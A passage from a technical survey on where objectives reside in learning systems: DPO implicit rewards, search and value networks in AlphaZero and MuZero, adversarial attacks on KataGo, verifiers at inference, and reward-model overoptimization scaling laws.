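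In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis from whole answers to single tokens. A token's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer to 250k and the job to a management position. A DPO model's token rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same at most others, even though the model's training comparisons had covered only whole summaries. The paper gave this as an illustration and reported no error rate. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token rewards through training and found that the top 20% of tokens at earlier points overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end.

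The same analysis shows that a policy can serve as its own scorer. If the policy is exactly optimal, searching for the continuation with the highest total of reward, penalty and future value gives the same result as searching for the most probable continuation under the policy. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five improved the summaries' win rates by 10–15%. Keeping more produced very long summaries that won less often, which the researchers took as a sign of overoptimization.

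### How well implicit rewards generalize

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would compare with an explicit reward model on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that DPO's implicit reward fitted the training comparisons about as well as an explicit reward model did. On five kinds of unfamiliar data, however, its accuracy fell by 3% on average and by 7% at worst.

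*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, shows a wider gap. The implicit reward of one DPO model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while the best explicit reward model ranked 70.0% correctly. Guessing would get 50%. But the two models were trained differently, so the type of reward may not explain the whole gap.

The most informative comparison is in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), for which Razin, Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. In one experiment, the preferred answers expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both types of model ranked every original pair correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still got every pair right, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right.

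An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the probability of "I agree" can lower that of an equivalent phrase in the same place. Implicit rewards do worse mostly when the wording changes. When Razin and colleagues moved models from general chat to maths or code, the implicit rewards matched or beat the explicit ones.

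The other experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The models' implicit rewards distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, but the same models never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

An implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the policy's behaviour shows no sign of the skill. Under the formula, with β at 0.5, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires only that training multiply the correct answer's odds against the wrong one by about 7.4. If those odds began at one in a trillion, the policy will still almost never give the correct answer.

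### Same behaviour in different places

Two systems answer the example prompt. One has a trained policy that gives the good answer 65% of the time. The other draws answers from the reference model and uses a scorer to accept or discard each one, as above. Their outputs have the same distribution, so you couldn't tell them apart from any number of answers, though the second might be slower.

The two systems behave differently when someone changes or removes the scorer. Swapping its two values, so that the bad answer gets 1 and the good one gets 0, lowers the sampling system's share of good answers from 65% to 3%. Removing the scorer instead lowers that share to 20%, the same as the reference model's. The trained policy stays at 65% in both cases. Khalaf and colleagues note that run-time methods let developers change how strongly the reward counts without training a new model for each setting.

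The two systems can also behave differently on unfamiliar prompts, and either may do better. The sampling system's output depends on how the scorer rates the candidates, while the trained policy's output depends on how its training generalizes. Even two training methods with the same theoretical optimum can generalize differently. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO and PPO models to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. DPO won 61% of the comparisons and PPO won 57%. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%.

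The equivalence also requires training to reach the exact optimum, and ordinary training may not get close. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes evidence that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. A model whose training stopped early needn't match π* for the reward its developers used. Sampling is also inexact, because the number of draws is finite and any value function is an estimate.

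Any policy has an implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything the policy does, so an implicit reward is not proof that the trained policy contains an objective. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that such a policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, because putting β log(π/π_ref) into the formula for π* gives π back. *From r to Q* has a similar result for single tokens, in which any language model's raw next-token scores, even those of a network with random weights, are the optimal action values for some reward.

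Suppose a program draws a random number and prints the good answer 65% of the time and the bad one otherwise. Its implicit reward gap, measured against the reference model in the example, is 1, even though it never scores either answer. Similarly, a deployed DPO model doesn't normally calculate its implicit reward when it answers, and an outsider would also need the reference model to calculate it.

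## Removing search and value networks from game-playing agents

Some game-playing programs calculate an explicit score for every position they examine. Board games also suit the delete test, because a researcher can switch off a component, play a few hundred games and count how many more the program loses. The best-studied programs come from one DeepMind family. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples in 2017, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi later that year, and MuZero worked without a copy of the rules in 2019.

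### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each move. The value estimates the result for the player to move, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. AlphaZero combines the two in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

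Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it leaves the part already explored. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection rule for AlphaGo Zero. At each position, the simulation takes the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of earlier simulations that took it. Q is the average value from those simulations, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which favours moves with high P and low N.

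Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. After 16 simulations, 12 have taken A, with an average value of 0.1, and 4 have taken B, with an average value of 0.3. With c at 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 4/13, or about 0.32, and B scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/5, or 0.54, so the next simulation takes B.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the program adds it to the tree. The program then passes the value back up the path and updates each move's average. It reverses the sign at each step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. If the new value is 0.5 for the player choosing between A and B, B's average rises to (4 × 0.3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.34.

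After a set number of simulations, the program chooses a move by visit count rather than average value. A high average may come from two or three lucky visits, but a move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. If A's average stayed at 0.1 and B's at 0.34 through 800 simulations, B would receive about 720 of the visits, even though the policy gave A a probability of 70% and B only 30%.

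The value estimates cause that reversal. If the value function gave every position the same score, the averages would be equal, the visits would settle near the policy's 70 to 30 split, and the program would play A. By the alter test, the value function works as an objective at run time. AlphaGo Zero also uses its value estimates to decide when to resign.

The search sometimes uses the real reward as well. AlphaGo Zero has the rules of Go, so it scores the final board directly when a simulation reaches the end of a game. Early in a game, most simulations stop long before the end and rely on the learned estimate.

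### Training on search results

During training, AlphaGo Zero plays both sides and searches before every move. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picks among moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that, it plays the most visited move.

Each position then supplies two targets. The value should match z, the game's eventual result, and the move probabilities p should match π, the share of visits each move received. The loss is

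(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. In the example, π is about 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so the update moves the policy away from 0.7 and 0.3 and towards those figures. The next search starts from better probabilities and produces better targets in turn. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run repeated this over 29 million games.

AlphaZero's policy learns to imitate moves that its value function helped to choose. Unlike soft actor-critic, which can drop its Q-functions after training, AlphaZero keeps its value function and searches again at every move, even though its policy has already learned much of what earlier searches found.

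### What MuZero learns in addition

AlphaZero uses the rules to work out which position follows a move. MuZero learns a substitute, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide into three functions:

- A representation function turns the observations so far, such as a Go board or several video-game frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
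- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search runs through hidden states instead of board positions and adds up the predicted rewards along each path. Training compares the predictions with the rewards received, the share of search visits each move got, and the later results. A hidden state does not have to resemble the board, as long as it leads to good predictions of these quantities.

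MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it does not use the rules to score games within its search.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in a tournament against the full program and several others. The raw network played whichever move had the highest probability, with no lookahead. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the raw network had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point gap on this scale means the stronger player has about a 75% chance of winning.

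Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of more than 100,000 to one. Nobody could confirm those odds by playing the two against each other, and the figure depends on results against players of intermediate strength. Still, the deletion plainly made the program much weaker. The player that remained was nonetheless strong, since AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that beat the European champion Fan Hui, was rated only 3,144 using its own search.

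This experiment can't show whether the lookahead or the value function contributed more. The raw network doesn't look ahead or use its value output, so the 2,130-point difference reflects their combined effect. Separating the two effects would have required other versions of AlphaGo Zero in the tournament. One could have used the value function to score the position after each legal move and looked no further. Another could have kept the policy and the search but estimated values by playing fast games to the end, much as older Go programs did.

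### Taking MuZero apart

DeepMind researchers later ran a more detailed series of removals on MuZero, using eight tasks (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020, *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Three involved controlling simulated bodies: Acrobot, a double pendulum the agent must swing up and balance; Cheetah, which must run; and Humanoid, which must stand. Two were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman. The others were Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman with changing mazes; the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban; and Go on a small 9×9 board.

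MuZero normally uses search to produce training targets, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves at run time. Hamrick and colleagues built versions that used search for only some of these purposes. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and full MuZero got 100.

| Task | Targets only | Data only | Targets and data | Full MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
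| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 100 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 100 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | 100 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 100 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 100 |
| **Median** | **68.5** | **66.7** | **90.3** | **100** |

A minimal version that looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and otherwise followed its policy, scored a median of 46.7. Most of MuZero's advantage over that version therefore came from search during training. The two uses of search in training helped in different games. Agents that used search only to gather data learned nothing in Sokoban but beat full MuZero on Hero and Minipacman.

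The last two columns matter most for locating the objective, because the agents in both were trained the same way and differ only in whether they search when tested.

Only Acrobot and Go improved greatly from the last step. In Go, the median win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, rose from 40% to 72%. In Sokoban, the share of puzzles solved rose from 85% to 97%, and in Hero the score hardly changed. Removing the search and testing only on Hero would therefore have shown almost no effect, even though the search chose every move the full agent made.

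Part of the gain may come from less random action selection rather than from lookahead. The agents without search sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities, whereas the search in this setup selects actions less and less randomly as training goes on. Less randomness also accounts for some of the benefit in soft actor-critic.

Hamrick and colleagues also varied how long trained agents searched on the seven tasks other than Go. Full MuZero beat the same agents without search by only 7.4 points. Raising the search to 625 simulations per move lowered the median to 4.7 points below normal MuZero, possibly because small errors in the learned dynamics build up over long imagined sequences. Replacing those dynamics with the environment's true simulator raised the median to only about 2 points above normal MuZero.

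Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar split between games. Longer searches made MuZero much stronger at Go, but on Atari the gains were slight and levelled off at about 100 simulations. With a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy, MuZero still played Atari well. They suggested that by the end of training, the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

In Minipacman, run-time search helped agents only somewhat in unfamiliar mazes, where the policy's habits fit less well. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the true simulator helped more after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes directly. Even with an accurate simulator, the agent has to judge the positions its moves lead to with a value function learned from other mazes.

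### Keeping the value function and removing the policy

AlphaGo Zero's raw network uses the policy without the value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues tried nearly the reverse on their trained agents by replacing the usual tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper. Their search ignored the policy's probabilities, passed the highest value it found back up the tree instead of the usual average, and chose the move with the highest value.

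Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when the search used the true simulator and the value function was the only learned part in use. In Sokoban, for example, the agent has five actions, so five steps of search evaluate each action once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest value. This did substantially worse than following the policy without search.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the policy and the value function. Training mostly covers positions reached by moves the policy favours, so the value function is trained on few positions reached by unusual moves, and its errors there are probably larger. The usual search seldom evaluates those positions, because a low P keeps a move's score down. Breadth-first search evaluates all of them and picks the move with the highest estimated value, which will often be the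 largest overestimate.

Suppose an agent picks whichever of five moves has the highest estimated value. One good move has a true value of 0.6, and the value function estimates it correctly. The other four have a true value of 0.3, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. A bad move that is overestimated gets 0.7 and beats the good one. All four estimates are too low only one time in 16, so the agent picks a bad move about 94% of the time. The value function's errors average out to zero across the moves, but picking the highest estimate consistently favors moves that are overestimated.

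This is a form of overoptimization, in which selecting too strongly for an imperfect score raises the score but lowers true quality. In MuZero, the policy guards against this by keeping the search among moves for which the value function is fairly reliable. The value function works as an objective only within that range, so engineers can't attach it to just any search.

### Choosing chess moves by value without search

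A value function can choose well without a policy or a search if its training covers bad moves as thoroughly as good ones. Google DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess program that works this way. The researchers used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The program computes a prediction for every legal move and plays the one with the highest.

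The largest version, with 270 million parameters, earned a rating of 2895, about grandmaster level, against humans in fast games on Lichess. This program does what the breadth-first agent did in Sokoban, one step deep, and it succeeds. The difference in training data is a likely reason, although the experiments also differ in game, network size and other respects.

The chess transformer doesn't look ahead, but it uses a learned objective to choose every move. Removing search from a program therefore doesn't necessarily remove its objective, which is why the AlphaGo Zero result is hard to interpret. The transformer gets its objective from earlier programs. It predicts Stockfish 16's estimates, and Stockfish 16's own evaluation network learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb.

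The program also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves had a predicted chance of winning near 100%, their scores no longer separated quick wins from moves that made no progress, so the program could switch between plans and sometimes fail to win. Its training target measured the chance of winning regardless of how long the win took.

### Exchanging training for search

The chess transformer avoids searching during play because Stockfish searched extensively beforehand to label the training positions. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, directly measured a similar trade-off between computation before play and search during play. He used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of various sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saving 2,800 snapshots during training.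 He then tested some of the 9×9 snapshots with searches of between 1 and 512 positions.

Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in search compute at equal playing strength. For a network of fixed size, a player that needed to search 450 positions would need about 30 after ten times as much training, and about 2 after a hundred times as much. Search can be reduced in this way until it contains a single position, at which point the network plays alone.

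Jones had expected computation at run time to be much less demanding than computation in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he suggested that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve moves across all the positions the player might meet.

Two Hex programs of equal strength may therefore depend on run-time search to very different degrees, and their ratings won't show the difference. The trade-off between training and search may differ in other games. On a 9×9 Hex board, Jones's best agents matched a program that plays perfectly, but no program plays full-size Go perfectly. His agents also used a 64-position search throughout training, so the result doesn't show that they could have learned without one.

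### An evaluation error that survives search

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained in the AlphaZero style, and with a modest amount of search it is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. These programs could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

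The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and a hard-coded rule against premature passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against the corrected program and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It beat KataGo at every level of search they tried, including without the passing rule:

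| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games played, the attacker's true win rate against KataGo searching 10 million positions per move could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. Search evidently helps, but with that much of it KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and still loses most games. The attacker isn't a good Go player in general, and human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

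In a typical lost game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The mistake survives the search because the search averages the value function's estimates. Suppose the value function gives 0.98 to nearly every position that contains the doomed ring. A search that examines a thousand such positions gets an average of about 0.98. If 10 of the simulations reach the capture and return −1, the average is still 0.96. Once the search finds the capture, it sends more simulations that way, but the number of continuations it must search to find it grows very quickly with depth. The policy may make the capture even harder to find by giving the attacker's winning moves a low probability.

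KataGo pursues its objective throughout these games, in the sense that it keeps choosing moves with high predicted values. The predictions are wrong, and evaluating positions 10 million times with the same value function doesn't make its errors independent.

Changing the network's training removes particular errors more effectively than longer search does. In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include some games that started from ring positions. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a later network that searched 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that network when it searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it searched 100,000.

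Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that a new attacker using a larger ring won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successively improved attackers, and the last attacker still won 42% of games at the same search level. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges.

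### Search around and inside language models

AlphaZero's search is separate code that an engineer can turn off. DeepMind's *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) compares this kind of search with search that has no code of its own. The researchers trained a language model on board games until it could reliably keep track of the board, suggest legal moves and estimate their values. They tested it on ordinary chess, chess with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex.

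In external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, using the language model to propose moves, predict the resulting positions and estimate values. No game engine checks the model's output. In internal search, the model learns to write out a search tree as text, including the moves it considers and their values, and then state its choice. Both kinds of search made the model substantially stronger, and the system reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than conventional engines.

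The delete test is straightforward for external search, because a developer can turn off the search program and use the model's first choice. For internal search, the nearest equivalent is to make the model answer without writing a tree, which removes the written values, but the model may still estimate values within its layers. An alter test looks more promising, because an experimenter could change a number in the written tree and see whether the final choice changes. If it doesn't, the tree may be a by-product of the answer instead of its cause. Tree search over ordinary text has the further problem that there is no game result, so the scores must come from some other source.

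General-purpose language models now play chess without an external search too. In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a tournament for eight of them without access to a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Models like these write long passages of reasoning before they move, but the tournament didn't compare their play with and without that reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much of o3's strength came from comparing possible moves and how much from patterns already in its weights. Dedicated engines have kept the older design. Stockfish 17.1, released in March 2025, uses a fast neural evaluation to guide a very large search.

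## Adding reward models and verifiers to language-model generation

A language model trained with PPO or GRPO normally generates answers without a scorer, so researchers have none to remove. Instead, they usually add a scorer to a trained model, keep the model's weights fixed and measure what changes. The scorer is usually a network trained on people's preferences or on answers marked right or wrong.

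### Ranking answers and weighting votes

The simplest systems, such as best-of-n, score only finished answers. When a question has a short final answer, as most maths problems do, the system can also use voting to choose among the samples. Majority voting returns the most common final answer and needs no scorer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer, then returns the answer with the largest total.

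Suppose a model writes six solutions to a problem. Three give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, two give 15 and score 0.7 and 0.6, and one gives 18 and scores 0.9. Majority voting returns 12. Weighted voting returns 15, because its scores total 1.3, compared with 0.6 for 12 and 0.9 for 18. Best-of-n returns 18.

A single solution that is scored too highly can make best-of-n choose the wrong answer, but in weighted voting the other solutions can outweigh it. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Weighted voting did best when a model generated eight or more solutions.

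In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to choose among a model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that a verifier chose better among complete solutions when its training labels covered each step (process supervision) instead of only the final answer (outcome supervision).

### Scoring an unfinished answer

A system can avoid some wasted work by scoring partial solutions and continuing only the good ones, since a solution that goes wrong in its first line is not worth finishing. The score can come from a reward model, which rates the text written so far, or from a value model, which predicts how the finished solution will turn out.

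The Game of 24 shows the difference between scoring whether a step is correct and scoring whether it can lead to a solution. A player must combine four numbers by arithmetic, using each one once, to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. Suppose a model starts with 6 − 4 = 2. The subtraction is correct, so a scorer that checks each step for errors gives it full marks. But the remaining numbers are 2, 1 and 1, which can't make anything larger than 4, so a good value model scores the same step near zero.

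Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed that what a scorer learns depends on its training labels. With process supervision, it learns whether each step is correct. Outcome supervision gives every step of a solution the same label, which is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If ten sampled solutions share an opening and seven of them end correctly, the score that minimizes the average squared error for that opening is 0.7, an estimate of its chance of success. A scorer trained only on final answers therefore acts as a value model when applied to unfinished solutions.

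Yu and colleagues used their value model to guide a beam search. The system writes K candidate first steps and keeps the b with the highest scores. It then writes K/b continuations of each, scores those, and repeats until the solutions are complete. For example, with K = 20 and b = 5, it would write four continuations of each of the five candidates it kept.

On the Game of 24, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 11% of problems when it always took the most likely token. A majority vote over 100 solutions solved 11.7%, so extra sampling alone barely helped. Beam search with 20 candidates per step solved 78.7%. On GSM8K, a search with 100 candidates reached 84.7%. The search results are slightly inflated because the researchers tried several beam sizes for each number of candidates and reported the best.

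### Keeping the critic from PPO

PPO trains a critic, which is a value model for unfinished text. Most developers discard it after training, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to choose tokens.

The main experiment trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to continue text with a chosen sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. When the target sentiment was positive, the test prompts were negative, which made the task harder. One prompt began "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The trained policy's most likely next word was "bad", and the text continued negatively. When the system also used the critic, the next word was "person" and the text ended positively.

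The method is a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, with tokens in place of moves and the critic as the value function. The system runs a new search for every token.

Liu and colleagues changed AlphaZero's search by starting the value of each untried token at the critic's estimate for the text before it, rather than at zero. AlphaZero's estimates stay between −1 and 1, but a PPO critic's can run into the tens. With untried tokens at zero, the first token tried can look so much better that the search never tries another. Without this change, the best success rate was 7 points lower.

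The full system ran 50 simulations for each token. These were the results for positive sentiment, all with the same trained policy:

| How the system chose its text | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% |
| Best-of-50, ranked by the critic | 51.5% |
| Critic rates each possible next token, without lookahead | 62.5% |
| Best-of-50, ranked by the reward model | 72.2% |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% |
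| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% |

For negative sentiment, the search with the critic raised success from 65.3% to 91.1%, and best-of-50 ranked by the critic reached 65.6%.

Best-of-50 looks useless in the second row only because the critic ranked the texts. PPO trains the critic to predict returns from unfinished text, and Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't train the critic's output on a finished text to match the reward. When the texts were ranked by the reward model, which was trained on finished texts, best-of-50 gained 20 points. In the tree search, where most of the texts are unfinished, the critic did better than the reward model.

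Human raters also preferred the sentiment of the searched text, by 49% to 27% for positive sentiment and 47% to 29% for negative, with the rest ties. But they found it less relevant to the prompt, by 44% to 37% for positive and 50% to 30% for negative. The reward measured only sentiment, so some loss of relevance isn't surprising.

More training could replace most of the search. A policy trained ten times as long reached 86.3% with no scorer at run time, although its text was less fluent by an automatic measure. Longer training also worked well with search, and a policy trained five times as long reached 96.2% when the two were combined. Jones found a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex.

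Liu and colleagues estimate that search with S simulations per token takes about 2S times as long as normal generation, before any savings from reusing parts of the tree. Their main experiment used 50 simulations per token, which makes it about 100 times as long. Ten simulations per token still gave 79.0%, which is most of the gain with a fifth of the simulations.

The benefit was much smaller in general chat. For a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, search raised the average reward from 1.72 to 1.75 and the win rate among human judges by 5 points. One possible reason is that the search lacked part of the training setup. Reattaching a critic properly also requires the reference model, the final value of β and any rescaling applied to the rewards in training. Because β and the reward scale had changed during the chatbot's training, its search left out the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that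 this omission makes overoptimization more likely.

### Verifiers for models trained without a critic

GRPO and similar methods leave no critic to keep. Sareen and colleagues deal with this by training one language model to write solutions and to judge them. Reinforcement learning already produces thousands of solutions marked right or wrong. They show these to the model along with a question asking whether the solution is correct, and train it to answer "Yes" or "No". The total objective is

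reinforcement-learning objective + λ × verification objective

where λ sets how much the second task counts. At run time, the model writes several solutions and then answers the question about each. Its probability of saying "Yes" is the score.

The researchers tested this on a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared it with a model that had the same reinforcement learning but no training as a judge, which they prompted to rate its own solutions. With 512 solutions per problem, joint training raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 4%. The jointly trained model could also match the comparison model with up to 32 times less computing. On graduate-level physics questions, which neither model had trained on, the accuracy gain was more than 10%.

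Some of this may have come from better solutions rather than better selection. Joint training sometimes improved the accuracy of a single answer without any selection, so the two models also differ as policies.

This design complicates the tests for locating an objective. The policy and the verifier share the same weights, and the model acts as a verifier only when prompted to judge whether a solution is correct. Deleting the scorer means omitting that prompt. Retraining the verifier to score by a different criterion would also change the policy, so a clean alter test would have to overwrite the scores after the model produces them.

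The verifier can also control how long the model works. In one experiment, Sareen and colleagues raised the length limit in stages until the model's confidence in its solution passed a threshold, so harder problems got more computation.

Token-by-token tree search would be very slow for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) searches over blocks of tokens instead. It uses a separate value model trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek models, with every token labelled by whether its trace ended up correct, incorrect or cut off at the length limit. At run time, the system generates several blocks, keeps the ones with the best predicted outcome and continues from there. Because a block is just a run of tokens, the system doesn't need to identify where one step of reasoning ends and the next begins.

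### The same reward model in training and at run time

A scorer helps only as long as the answers it scores highly are good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of stronger optimization against a reward model. The study used the same reward models for best-of-n and PPO, so it is close to a direct test of whether it matters where the objective sits.

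Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and optimized a language model against each proxy. As optimization continued, the language model's gold score first rose and then fell.

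With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy. α reflects how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down, and both take different values for the two methods. (This β isn't the price of KL divergence in PPO.)

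With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where it equals 1. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 draws by the usual formula for best-of-n. At around 22,000 draws, d is 3 and the gain has dropped to 0.75, so the extra draws make the answers worse as well as costing money.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

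PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also moved further before quality fell. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. When they compared gold scores at equal proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, though PPO's gold score was lower at first and reached a higher peak.

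Removing the reward model after training doesn't protect a system from that model's errors, because the policy has already learned to produce the answers that the reward model overrates. An operator who has set n too high in best-of-n sampling can lower it and get better answers on the next question, but an overtrained policy needs an earlier copy of the weights or more training.

Larger proxy reward models trained on more comparisons held up better under optimization, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had an effect like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. The gold scores came from a network rather than from people, so the exact curves may not hold for human judgement.

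Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, which train directly on comparisons. It reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result is better evidence that quality rises and then falls as d increases than it is for that particular formula.

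### Why more candidates can make answers worse

Random error in the scores doesn't explain a decline. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Then, on average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is noise, so an answer that scores 3 points above average is really about 1.5 points above. Gao and colleagues point out that errors like this make the gains smaller than they look, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

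Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that whether errors cause a decline depends on how common very large errors are. If they are as rare as in a normal distribution, the quality of best-of-n answers keeps improving as n grows. If they are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, quality levels off. If they are much more common than that, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from an exceptionally good answer, and quality falls back to that of an answer picked at random.

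The quality of the selected answer can fall further if the scoring errors depend on quality. When the scores of bad answers vary the most, the highest scores go to bad answers as n grows, and best-of-n does worse than a random pick, even if the errors are normally distributed.

Average accuracy can easily miss such problems. With 64 draws, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues therefore look at Q(u), the average true quality of answers at each percentile u of the score. The quality that best-of-n delivers is

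V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near the top.

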